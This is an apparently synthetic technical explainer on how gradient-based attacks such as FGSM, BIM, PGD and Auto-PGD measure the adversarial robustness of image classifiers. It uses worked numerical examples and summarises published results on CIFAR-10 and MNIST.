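# PGD and AutoAttack: what gradient-based attacks measure about a classifier's robustness, and where they disagree

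## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what is robust accuracy?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, kept within a stated limit, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. For example, a neural network may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after someone shifts its colour values by amounts too slight for a person to notice. To measure how well a classifier withstands such changes, researchers search for adversarial perturbations on a set of test images and count the images for which the search fails. The two main tools for this are PGD (projected gradient descent), which uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to find changes that increase the loss, and AutoAttack, which runs a fixed set of four attacks, including two improved versions of PGD. They often give different scores for the same classifier, and interpreting the difference requires knowing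 what an attack can establish.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. It also showed that the effect differs from ordinary sensitivity to noise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, so attackers search for perturbations instead of sampling them at random.

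### Logits, loss and the gradient with respect to the input

CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most published robustness scores, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes (aeroplane, car, bird, cat and so on). Each image x is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, scaled to between 0 and 1. A classifier turns x into ten raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z₁₀, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

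Two quantities describe how close the classifier is to a mistake on an image whose correct class is y:

- The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is near 0 when the classifier is confident and right, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0.
- The margin is z_y minus the highest of the other logits. A negative margin means a wrong answer.

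In training, an optimiser lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights while the images stay fixed. An attacker does the reverse, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, explain: the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the image to raise the loss. This takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value rises. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out for cross-entropy:

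∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

A step along this gradient pushes the correct class's logit down and the other logits up, with the most weight on the wrong classes that already have the highest predicted probabilities. Backpropagation, which also trains the network, computes the gradient efficiently.

### The threat model

"Small change" needs a definition before anyone can test a claim of robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask every defence to come with a threat model that states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For robust accuracy the goal is any wrong answer at all. (A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class, but its successes count just the same.)

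The attacker can usually add any perturbation δ whose size in some norm is at most ε, as long as x + δ still has valid pixel values. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single colour value. In the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual limits on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 means that each value can change by at most 8 on that scale.

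Under the ℓ∞ limit, an attacker may move all 3,072 values by 8 steps at once, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker may move one colour value by 127 steps if the others stay unchanged. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so a score under one norm can't replace a score under the other. The ℓ∞ setting gets most of the attention. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ 8/255 on the public leaderboard RobustBench, against 20 at ℓ2 0.5.

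Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, originally motivated the ℓ∞ norm by storage precision. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. A limit of 8/255 is well beyond what this argument supports and rests on a looser one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the leaderboard, takes its limits from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the limit. Otherwise, a classifier could be marked wrong for answering "dog" when the perturbation had turned a cat into a dog.

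Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be the probabilities or just the predicted label. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming a white-box attacker, following the security principle that nobody should rely on keeping a system's design secret. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, and one of the four attacks in AutoAttack is black-box.

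### The attacker's problem

For one image x with correct class y, the attacker wants to solve

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]³⁰⁷²

where L is a loss such as cross-entropy. The same maximisation sits inside adversarial training, the standard method for making a classifier robust, in which an attack perturbs the training images at every step and the optimiser then lowers the loss on the perturbed versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the two parts as one min-max problem: minimise, over the weights, the average of the highest loss the attacker can reach.

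For a linear classifier, the most damaging perturbation can be computed exactly. Suppose there are two classes, the score w·x + b is positive when the classification is correct, and the bounds on valid pixel values are ignored. The most damaging perturbation then moves every colour value by the full ε against the sign of its weight, δ = −ε·sign(w), and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score drops by about 0.96. If the attacker chose each sign at random, the changes would mostly cancel, with an average effect of zero and a typical effect of about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the exact perturbation on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

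Deep networks have no such formula, so attackers increase the loss step by step. The loss is a surrogate for what they want, which is a wrong answer. Tiny changes to the image almost never flip the answer, so it has no useful gradient to follow. The cross-entropy loss does have one, but it doesn't track the answer exactly. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the answer is right. A loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 means that the correct class has less than a tenth, so some other class must have more and the answer is wrong. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with probability 0.40 and two wrong classes with 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92 and the answer is still right. Another perturbation leaves the correct class with 0.45 and a single wrong class with 0.55.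 The loss is lower, 0.80, but the answer is wrong. A search that kept only the highest-loss point would discard the second perturbation, even though it is the only one that fools the classifier.

The negative of the margin is a surrogate without this defect. It is positive exactly when the classifier's answer is wrong, so its highest value inside the limit is positive whenever an adversarial perturbation exists, as Croce and Hein note. But an attack that climbs step by step can stop at a peak below that highest value.

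### Why every attack gives an upper bound

Robust accuracy under an attack is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack has perturbed them. True robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation in the threat model. The zero perturbation is always in the threat model, so an image that the classifier gets wrong unperturbed counts as an error in both.

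True robust accuracy depends only on whether an adversarial perturbation within ε exists for each image, not on the attack algorithm or what the attacker knows. Anyone can check a perturbation that an attack returns by measuring its size and running the classifier once. If the size is within ε and the answer is wrong, the image isn't robust, however crude the attack was. If the attack returns nothing, either no adversarial perturbation exists or the search missed one, and we can't tell which from the failed attack alone.

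The images that survive an attack include every truly robust image, and possibly some vulnerable ones that the attack failed to break. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound that overstates the model's robustness. This assumes a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. For randomised classifiers, even the definition of robust accuracy is less clear. A lower bound requires a proof for each image that no allowed perturbation causes a misclassification, and the share of images with such a proof is the verified robust accuracy.

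Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds, and a list of failed attacks can't show that. Random trials help very little. In their example, a system fails once in a billion random draws, so a tester who makes a million draws has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Exhaustive search would work in principle, but even if the attacker may change each colour value only by whole steps, from −8 to +8, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

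### Why nobody simply computes the true value

A cleverer exact method might avoid the enumeration, but it is unlikely to be fast on every network. Croce and colleagues state that computing exact robust accuracy under an ℓp limit is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning networks with one hidden layer. NP-hard means, roughly, that a method whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the problem would also give fast solutions to a huge family of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. With no hidden layer, the classifier is linear, and the formula above settles the two-class case.

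The difficulty comes from the hidden units. A ReLU, the most common type, outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is either on or off. Once someone fixes which units are on, the whole network becomes linear, and standard linear programming quickly decides whether that pattern allows a wrong answer. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and for 300 units that is about 10⁹⁰. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, make both halves of this precise. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. If it may grow, one hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness. (They also repaired flaws in the original 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues.)

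*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit is NP-complete, and that deciding it has none is coNP-complete. This formalises the asymmetry in evidence described above. A perturbation is a short proof that one exists, but no one knows of a comparably short proof that works for every case where none exists. Maximising the surrogate loss instead does not avoid the difficulty, since *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that doing so over a box of perturbations is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

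All of these are worst-case results. The proofs build special networks that encode logic puzzles, and trained image classifiers might be easier to verify. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network, even after small random noise is added to every weight. The hard cases therefore don't all depend on delicately balanced weights, though the theorem doesn't establish whether typical trained networks are hard. In practice, exact methods exist, but Croce and colleagues report that they don't scale to large models. For most classifiers of interest, the published figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

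### A worked example with ten images

For example, a classifier might label nine of ten unaltered test images correctly. Of those nine, it still labels five correctly after attack A and four after attack B. It labels three correctly whichever attack is used.

| Images | Unperturbed | After attack A | After attack B | Truly robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right | right | right | unknown |
| 4–5 | right | right | wrong | no |
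| 6 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 7–9 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | – | – | no |

Clean accuracy is 90%, and robust accuracy is 50% under A and 40% under B. All three figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Images 4 and 5 survive A but not B, and image 6 survives B but not A. Only images 1 to 3 survive both attacks, so true robust accuracy is at most 30%, which is a tighter bound than the other three. It could be 30%, 20%, 10% or 0%, and the table doesn't show which.

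Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count, in which an image survives only if every attack fails on it, and AutoAttack scores its four attacks the same way. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 40% and ignore an image that only A broke. Averaging the two attacks would give 45%, which is worse because adding a weak third attack would raise the average. In the image-by-image count, a third attack can only lower the 30% or leave it unchanged.

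## How do BIM and PGD search for a high-loss perturbation?

BIM (the Basic Iterative Method) and PGD both repeat the step used in an earlier attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, at the clean image, and moves every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. BIM takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. PGD does the same from random starting points.

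### Why FGSM uses the sign of the gradient

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the clean image x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ = L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

FGSM maximises the right-hand side as if it were exact. An ℓ∞ limit restricts each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can choose each one without regard to the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation for the linearised loss is therefore

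δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, the counterpart of the drop of ε‖w‖₁ for a linear classifier. The size of gᵢ plays no part in the choice. Even a colour value with a tiny gradient moves by the full ε, because holding it back would save nothing that the attacker could spend elsewhere. The bounds on valid pixel values also apply to each value separately, so clipping x + δ to the range from 0 to 1 still gives the best step for the linearised loss.

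An ℓ2 limit works differently, because all the changes draw on one shared budget: their squares may add up to at most ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂, with equality only if δ points along g and has length ε. The best step is then

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

In the ℓ2 step, an input value with twice the gradient gets twice the change. With g = (1, 2) and ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ step is (0.1, 0.1) and the ℓ2 step is about (0.045, 0.089). The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the ℓ2 version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

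One such step can greatly increase an undefended network's error rate. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network (a type of deep network), and training the network on FGSM images reduced its error rate against FGSM to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger limits, networks trained this way overfit to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and have no robustness to attacks with more steps. According to Carlini and colleagues, FGSM was only meant to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, and nobody should use it alone to evaluate a defence.

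FGSM goes wrong when the gradient changes direction between the clean image and the edge of the allowed region. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) puts this precisely for the ℓ2 case. If the loss is locally convex, the best perturbation δ* satisfies

δ* = ε · ∇L(x + δ*) / ‖∇L(x + δ*)‖₂

so it has to point along the gradient at its own endpoint, whereas the one-step attack uses the gradient at the start. If the two gradients have the same direction, one step is enough. Otherwise, the attacker has to move, compute the gradient again and correct course.

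### BIM

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into an iterative attack:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size. Clip moves each colour value to the nearest value that is both valid and within ε of the original. In ℓ∞ this is exactly a projection, meaning it returns the closest point in the threat model.

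The earlier derivation also justifies the clipped step. Among all images that are within α of the current one and inside the threat model, the clipped step reaches the one with the highest linearised loss. So BIM solves a series of small linear problems, each with a fresh gradient. (For an ℓ2 limit, the step becomes α · g/‖g‖₂, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer.)

Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 on the 0–255 scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this number by rule of thumb so that the image could reach the edge of the allowed region with a manageable amount of computation. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, BIM fooled an Inception v3 classifier more often than FGSM did for ε below 48. FGSM fooled it more often at larger ε, but mostly by adding so much noise that people couldn't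 recognise the images either.

### PGD

Mądry and colleagues use the same update, and credit it to earlier work by Kurakin and colleagues:

x₀ = a random point in the threat model,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where Π is the projection. The attack climbs the loss, but they describe it as projected gradient descent on the negative loss, hence the name.

PGD differs from BIM in its starting point. BIM starts at the clean image and is deterministic, so rerunning it with the same settings gives the same result. PGD starts at a random point, usually drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ box around the image. A tester can therefore run it several times on the same image, with each run called a restart, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, identify random initialisation as the only difference between the two algorithms, and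 Carlini and colleagues consider them so similar that a tester gains little by running both.

A random start can also help against some weakly defended models whose gradients are misleading close to the clean image but informative a short distance away. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying random starts at least once, and report that earlier work got good results with 10 or more starts.

More steps usually make the attack stronger, up to a point. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, with ε = 8/255, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps of 2/255, and 45.8% with 20 steps of the same size. On another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Yang and colleagues found that most of the drop in accuracy came in the first three steps. Accuracy after successive steps was 65.5%, 52.8%, 46.7%, 44.9%, 43.8%, 43.4% and 43.2%.

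The sign is harder to justify over many steps than over one, because steps that are each the best locally need not lead to the best endpoint. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that the textbook projected gradient method uses the gradient itself, and that the sign version may not converge even on convex problems. Yet dropping the sign made the attack slightly weaker when Yang and colleagues tuned the step size for both versions. The classifier's accuracy was 43.2% under the sign version and 44.5% under the raw-gradient version. After seven steps, the sign version had pushed 86.9% of the colour values to their limit, against 59.1% for the raw version, which left many values near zero. A third version lowered accuracy slightly further, to 42.9%. It uses raw gradients but lets the running perturbation go beyond ε, clipping it only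 when computing the gradient and at the end. It had only 70.6% of the values at the limit, so pushing values to the limit can't fully explain why the sign works well.

### A worked example with two variables

Let a and b be the changes to two colour values, each limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, and let the loss, measured relative to the clean image, be

L = a + 2b − 30ab

Suppose the classifier's answer changes from right to wrong when L reaches 0.3. The gradient is (1 − 30b, 2 − 30a), so the best direction for a depends on the current value of b, and vice versa.

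At the clean image, a = b = 0 and the gradient is (1, 2). Both signs are positive, so FGSM moves to (0.1, 0.1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, just enough to flip the answer. But the term −30ab subtracts 0.3, so the actual loss is 0, no higher than at the start.

BIM with a step size of 0.04 sets off in the same direction but corrects itself after one step:

| Steps taken | Point (a, b) | Loss | Gradient at this point |
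|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 2) |
| 1 | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.072 | (−0.2, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0, 0.08) | 0.16 | (−1.4, 2) |
| 3 | (−0.04, 0.1) | 0.28 | (−2, 3.2) |
| 4 | (−0.08, 0.1) | 0.36 | (−2, 4.4) |
| 5 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | (−2, 5) |

After the first step, the gradient for a is negative, so a goes back down while b keeps rising. The third step takes b to 0.12, and the projection returns it to 0.1. The classifier's prediction changes at the fourth step. After the fifth, the projection undoes any further move, and BIM stays at (−0.1, 0.1), which has the highest loss in the square.

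If PGD draws the random start (0.08, −0.02), where the gradient is (1.6, −0.4), the same step size takes it to (0.1, −0.06) and then to (0.1, −0.1), where the loss is 0.2. The gradient there is (4, −1), which points out of the square in both variables, so PGD stays there. This point is a local maximum, but the classifier still answers correctly. Of the three attacks, only BIM finds an adversarial perturbation.

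Restarts make this failure less likely. If the steps are very small, every start with b > a − 1/30 leads to the successful corner, and this region covers about 65% of the square. A single random start therefore fails about 35% of the time, but three independent starts all fail only about 4% of the time. BIM succeeds here because the clean image, where it starts, happens to lie in this region. For a different loss, the clean image could lie on the wrong side of the boundary, and BIM would fail every time.

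### Is PGD a "universal" first-order attack?

If the loss of real networks had many peaks of very different heights, a tester would learn little from a few restarts. Mądry and colleagues investigated whether this was so in 2017, when earlier work had concluded that the maximisation was intractable. They first ran PGD from 20 random starts on each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the runs on each image ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10. They then ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from each dataset, against both a normally trained and an adversarially trained network. For each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers.

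Two endpoints were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ℓ∞ box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. The loss dipped along the line between two endpoints, so they were separate local maxima with nearly equal loss.

From this they inferred that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that an attack uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They conjectured that no such attack would find a much higher loss than PGD, in which case a network that withstands PGD would withstand all of them. They compared this with cryptography, where a cipher only has to resist attackers with feasible computing power. They acknowledged that isolated peaks with much higher losses could exist, but thought these would be hard to find with first-order methods.

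The clustering does support a narrower claim. If 100,000 random starts turn up no outlier, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.003% of starts lead to one, for that image, network and set of PGD settings. The experiment sampled the places where PGD stops, which may not be representative of all the peaks. It would miss a higher peak that attracts a smaller share of starts, or one that only an attack with different steps or a different loss tends to reach.

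Runs that end at almost the same loss can still differ in whether they fool the classifier, because cross-entropy doesn't track the classifier's answer exactly. Even in the results of Mądry and colleagues, the starting point mattered for some images. Their MNIST model had 93.2% accuracy under a single 40-step run and 90.4% under the worst of 20 runs, so on nearly 3% of the images, the single run failed but another succeeded.

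Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) show in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that the loss can have several peaks even for a linear classifier, if it has at least three classes. In their example, the input is a single number and the correct class is 0. Moving right raises the score of class 1, but not enough to overtake class 0 within the perturbation limit. Moving left raises the score of class 2, which does overtake it. PGD climbs towards whichever wrong class is ahead at its starting point, so it succeeds from half of the starts, and two restarts give a success rate of 75%. They also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes, and PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial perturbation. On such models, PGD succeeds every time if it is run once for each wrong class, with that class's logit minus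 the correct class's logit as the loss.

This method uses only gradients, so it is a fair test of the conjecture. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 model only slightly, from 45.8% to 44.03%, so the conjecture was roughly right for the models that inspired it.

For other models it can be badly misleading. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested two cheap defences that add a penalty on the logits during training: clean logit pairing, which pulls the logits of different images together, and logit squeezing, which keeps them small. For individual MNIST images, they plotted the final losses from 10,000 random starts, as Mądry and colleagues had done with 100,000. On some images, only rare starts reached a loss above log 10, where the answer must be wrong. Holding the steps fixed and going from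 one start to 10,000 had these effects on robust accuracy over 1,000 test images:

| MNIST model | 1 start | 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 92.7% | 88.0% |

How tightly the losses cluster therefore depends on the model, so a tester can't assume tight clustering for a new defence. PGD itself broke these models, so it could still be universal if given enough starts, but that version of the conjecture is of little practical use because nobody knows in advance how many starts are enough. It also doesn't cover attacks that use no gradients, and true robust accuracy has to account for those too.

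The benefit of restarts also varies a lot between adversarially trained models. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%, though it used a subset of 1,000 images, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable. By contrast, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, gained at most 0.34 percentage points from restarts on seven CIFAR models, within a total budget of 500 steps per image. The choice of starting points also matters, as *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) found that points chosen to make the model's outputs more varied led to successful attacks on more images than the same number of ordinary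 random ones.

### What "PGD-20" leaves unsaid

Papers often report robust accuracy under "PGD-20" or "PGD-10", where the number is the step count. This label omits several other choices that affect the score.

- The step size. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of 2/255, a quarter of ε, so a colour value could travel five times ε in total. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) also used 20 steps for most of its models, but each was only 0.003 with ε = 0.031. The total is 0.060, slightly too little to cross from one edge of the allowed range to the other. Some papers tie the step size to the number of steps: *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses 2.5ε divided by the number of steps.
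- The starting points. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses "PGD-20" for two different attacks in the same paper. The robust accuracies come from three random starts per image with the worst result kept, while the plots of how the loss develops come from a single start. The start may not even be random, since Doldo and colleagues call a version that begins at the clean image the "simplest form of PGD", which in the terms used here is BIM. Authors also count differently: "1 restart" in the results of Mądry and colleagues means a single run, which others describe as "no restarts".
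- The loss. Cross-entropy is the usual choice, but some testers maximise the negative margin instead.
- The point that counts. An attack can return its last point, the point with the highest loss, or any point along the way that fools the classifier. The last rule is the strongest, because the point with the highest loss isn't always one that fools the classifier. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) checks for a wrong answer at every step of every restart. Doldo and colleagues report that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) makes no such check during the run.

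Step size can change which of two attacks is stronger. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested neural networks that detect phishing sites and network intrusions, and found that PGD with 10 steps of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM. Ten such steps can move a feature by at most 0.10, but the tests included perturbation limits of up to 0.30, which FGSM reaches in one step. With ten steps of 0.05 or more, PGD was the stronger attack, though both versions would be called "PGD-10".

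Longer labels help only if the paper defines them. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), "PGD-10×5" means ten runs rather than five, with five restarts at each of two step sizes (ε/4 and ε/10), plus a one-step perturbation. The attack keeps whichever of the 11 candidates lowers the margin most.

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report every setting and how they chose it, and to check that doubling the number of steps doesn't make the attack succeed on more images. The second check matters because no fixed group of settings works reliably. Gowal and colleagues found that the common default, sign steps of about ε/10 on the cross-entropy loss, was suboptimal on every dataset and model they tried over a year.

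## Why does PGD miss perturbations, and how does APGD change its step size and loss?

PGD uses the same step size for the whole run, and the gradient of its cross-entropy loss can be exactly zero. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to fix both weaknesses without any knowledge of the model. APGD shortens its steps when progress slows, and it can maximize a loss that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The tester sets only the number of iterations.

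### Why a fixed step size stalls

A sign step of size α moves a colour value by exactly α, unless the projection cuts the move short. If the loss peaks 0.3α away, the step overshoots the peak by 0.7α, the next gradient points back, and the value returns to where it was. The value can keep alternating between these two positions without getting closer to the peak. An attack that starts at the clean image with α = ε/4 can shift each colour value by only nine different amounts, from −ε to ε in steps of ε/4 (ignoring the bounds on valid pixel values). More iterations let the attack try more combinations of these shifts, but not shifts of any other size.

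PGD can also stop making progress because it enters a loop. Without momentum, each point depends only on the previous one, so an attack that returns to an earlier point repeats the same steps until it runs out of them. Doldo and colleagues looked for loops in runs of up to 1,000 steps of ε/4 by storing a short fingerprint of every perturbation. On four of their five ImageNet models, the median image on which PGD failed had entered a loop after 72 to 88 steps, so the remaining 900 or so would have been repetition. All the loops they found were on the boundary of the allowed region. Their explanation is that the loss peak often lies just outside the boundary, and the projected steps alternate between two points on either side of the peak. Loops can't explain every plateau, though. On two CIFAR models, stopping at the first loop saved less than 2% of the steps, because most runs reached 1,000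 steps without entering one.

Momentum makes exact loops less likely, but Croce and Hein found that the loss still plateaus with it. They attacked four adversarially trained models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, running 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The cross-entropy loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which didn't give better final results. A score from 1,000 iterations can therefore be hardly more informative than one from 50.

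Choosing the fixed step size more carefully only partly helps. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* found that small steps made PGD weaker than FGSM, and it recommends a step of ε divided by the number of steps. This scales the step with the perturbation limit, but the attack then reaches the edge of the allowed range only if the gradient never changes sign. If the attack starts in the wrong direction, it has too few steps left to reach the opposite edge.

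### How APGD sets its step size

For an ℓ∞ limit, each APGD iteration has two parts:

uₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75 (uₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25 (xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second line moves three quarters of the way to that step's endpoint and adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum. The first iteration has no previous move, so it is a plain PGD step. For an ℓ2 limit, the gradient divided by its length replaces the sign. Researchers also use APGD to train models. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) runs it as the attack in adversarial training, including a version for limits on the sum of the absolute changes, which moves only the colour values with the largest gradients.

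The step size starts at η = 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, so a step from any position in it takes a colour value to one edge. Early on, uₜ₊₁ is therefore a corner of the ℓ∞ box, and the attack moves across the whole region before it settles anywhere.

APGD reconsiders the step size at a series of checkpoints, which are fixed fractions pⱼ of the iteration budget, rounded up to whole iterations:

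p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

The first interval takes up 22% of the budget, and each later one is three percentage points shorter, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations long, and the checkpoints come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

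- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. At the first checkpoint, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
- APGD left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

The second condition catches loops that the first can miss. Suppose the loss rises three times, drops back to where it was, and repeats this pattern. Between iterations 41 and 57, it rises in 12 of the 16 steps, which is exactly 75%, so the first condition doesn't apply. But the highest loss stays the same, so APGD halves the step under the second condition, unless it already did so at iteration 41.

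APGD keeps a record of the point with the highest loss so far. Whenever it halves the step, it jumps back to that point and continues from there, since short steps are only useful close to a good candidate. If it halves at every checkpoint, the step has shrunk from 2ε to ε/64 by iteration 93. (The last checkpoint comes too late to matter.)

Because the checkpoints are fractions of the budget, a longer run explores for longer. The first possible halving comes at iteration 220 in a run of 1,000 iterations, compared with iteration 22 in a run of 100. In the experiment on the four adversarially trained models, Croce and Hein also ran APGD with six budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. With larger budgets, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. At every budget, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum at any of the seven fixed step sizes, and it almost always reduced the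 model's accuracy further.

The two-variable example from the discussion of BIM shows what momentum can do before the first checkpoint. The loss was L = a + 2b − 30ab, with a and b both limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, and the classifier's answer became wrong when L reached 0.3. PGD with a fixed step of 2ε = 0.2 goes from the clean image to (0.1, 0.1), then to (−0.1, −0.1), then back to (0.1, 0.1), and so on forever. The loss at these two points is 0 and −0.6, so the attack fails. APGD starts with the same step size:

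| Iterations | Point (a, b) | Loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 2) |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (−2, −1) |
| 2 | (−0.025, −0.025) | −0.094 | (1.75, 2.75) |
| 3 | (0.0375, 0.0375) | 0.070 | (−0.125, 0.875) |
| 4 | (−0.05, 0.1) | 0.3 | (−2, 3.5) |
| 5 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | (−2, 5) |

The second iteration stops well short of the opposite corner. From the third point on, the gradients for a and b have different signs. APGD fools the classifier at the fourth iteration and reaches the highest loss in the square at the fifth.

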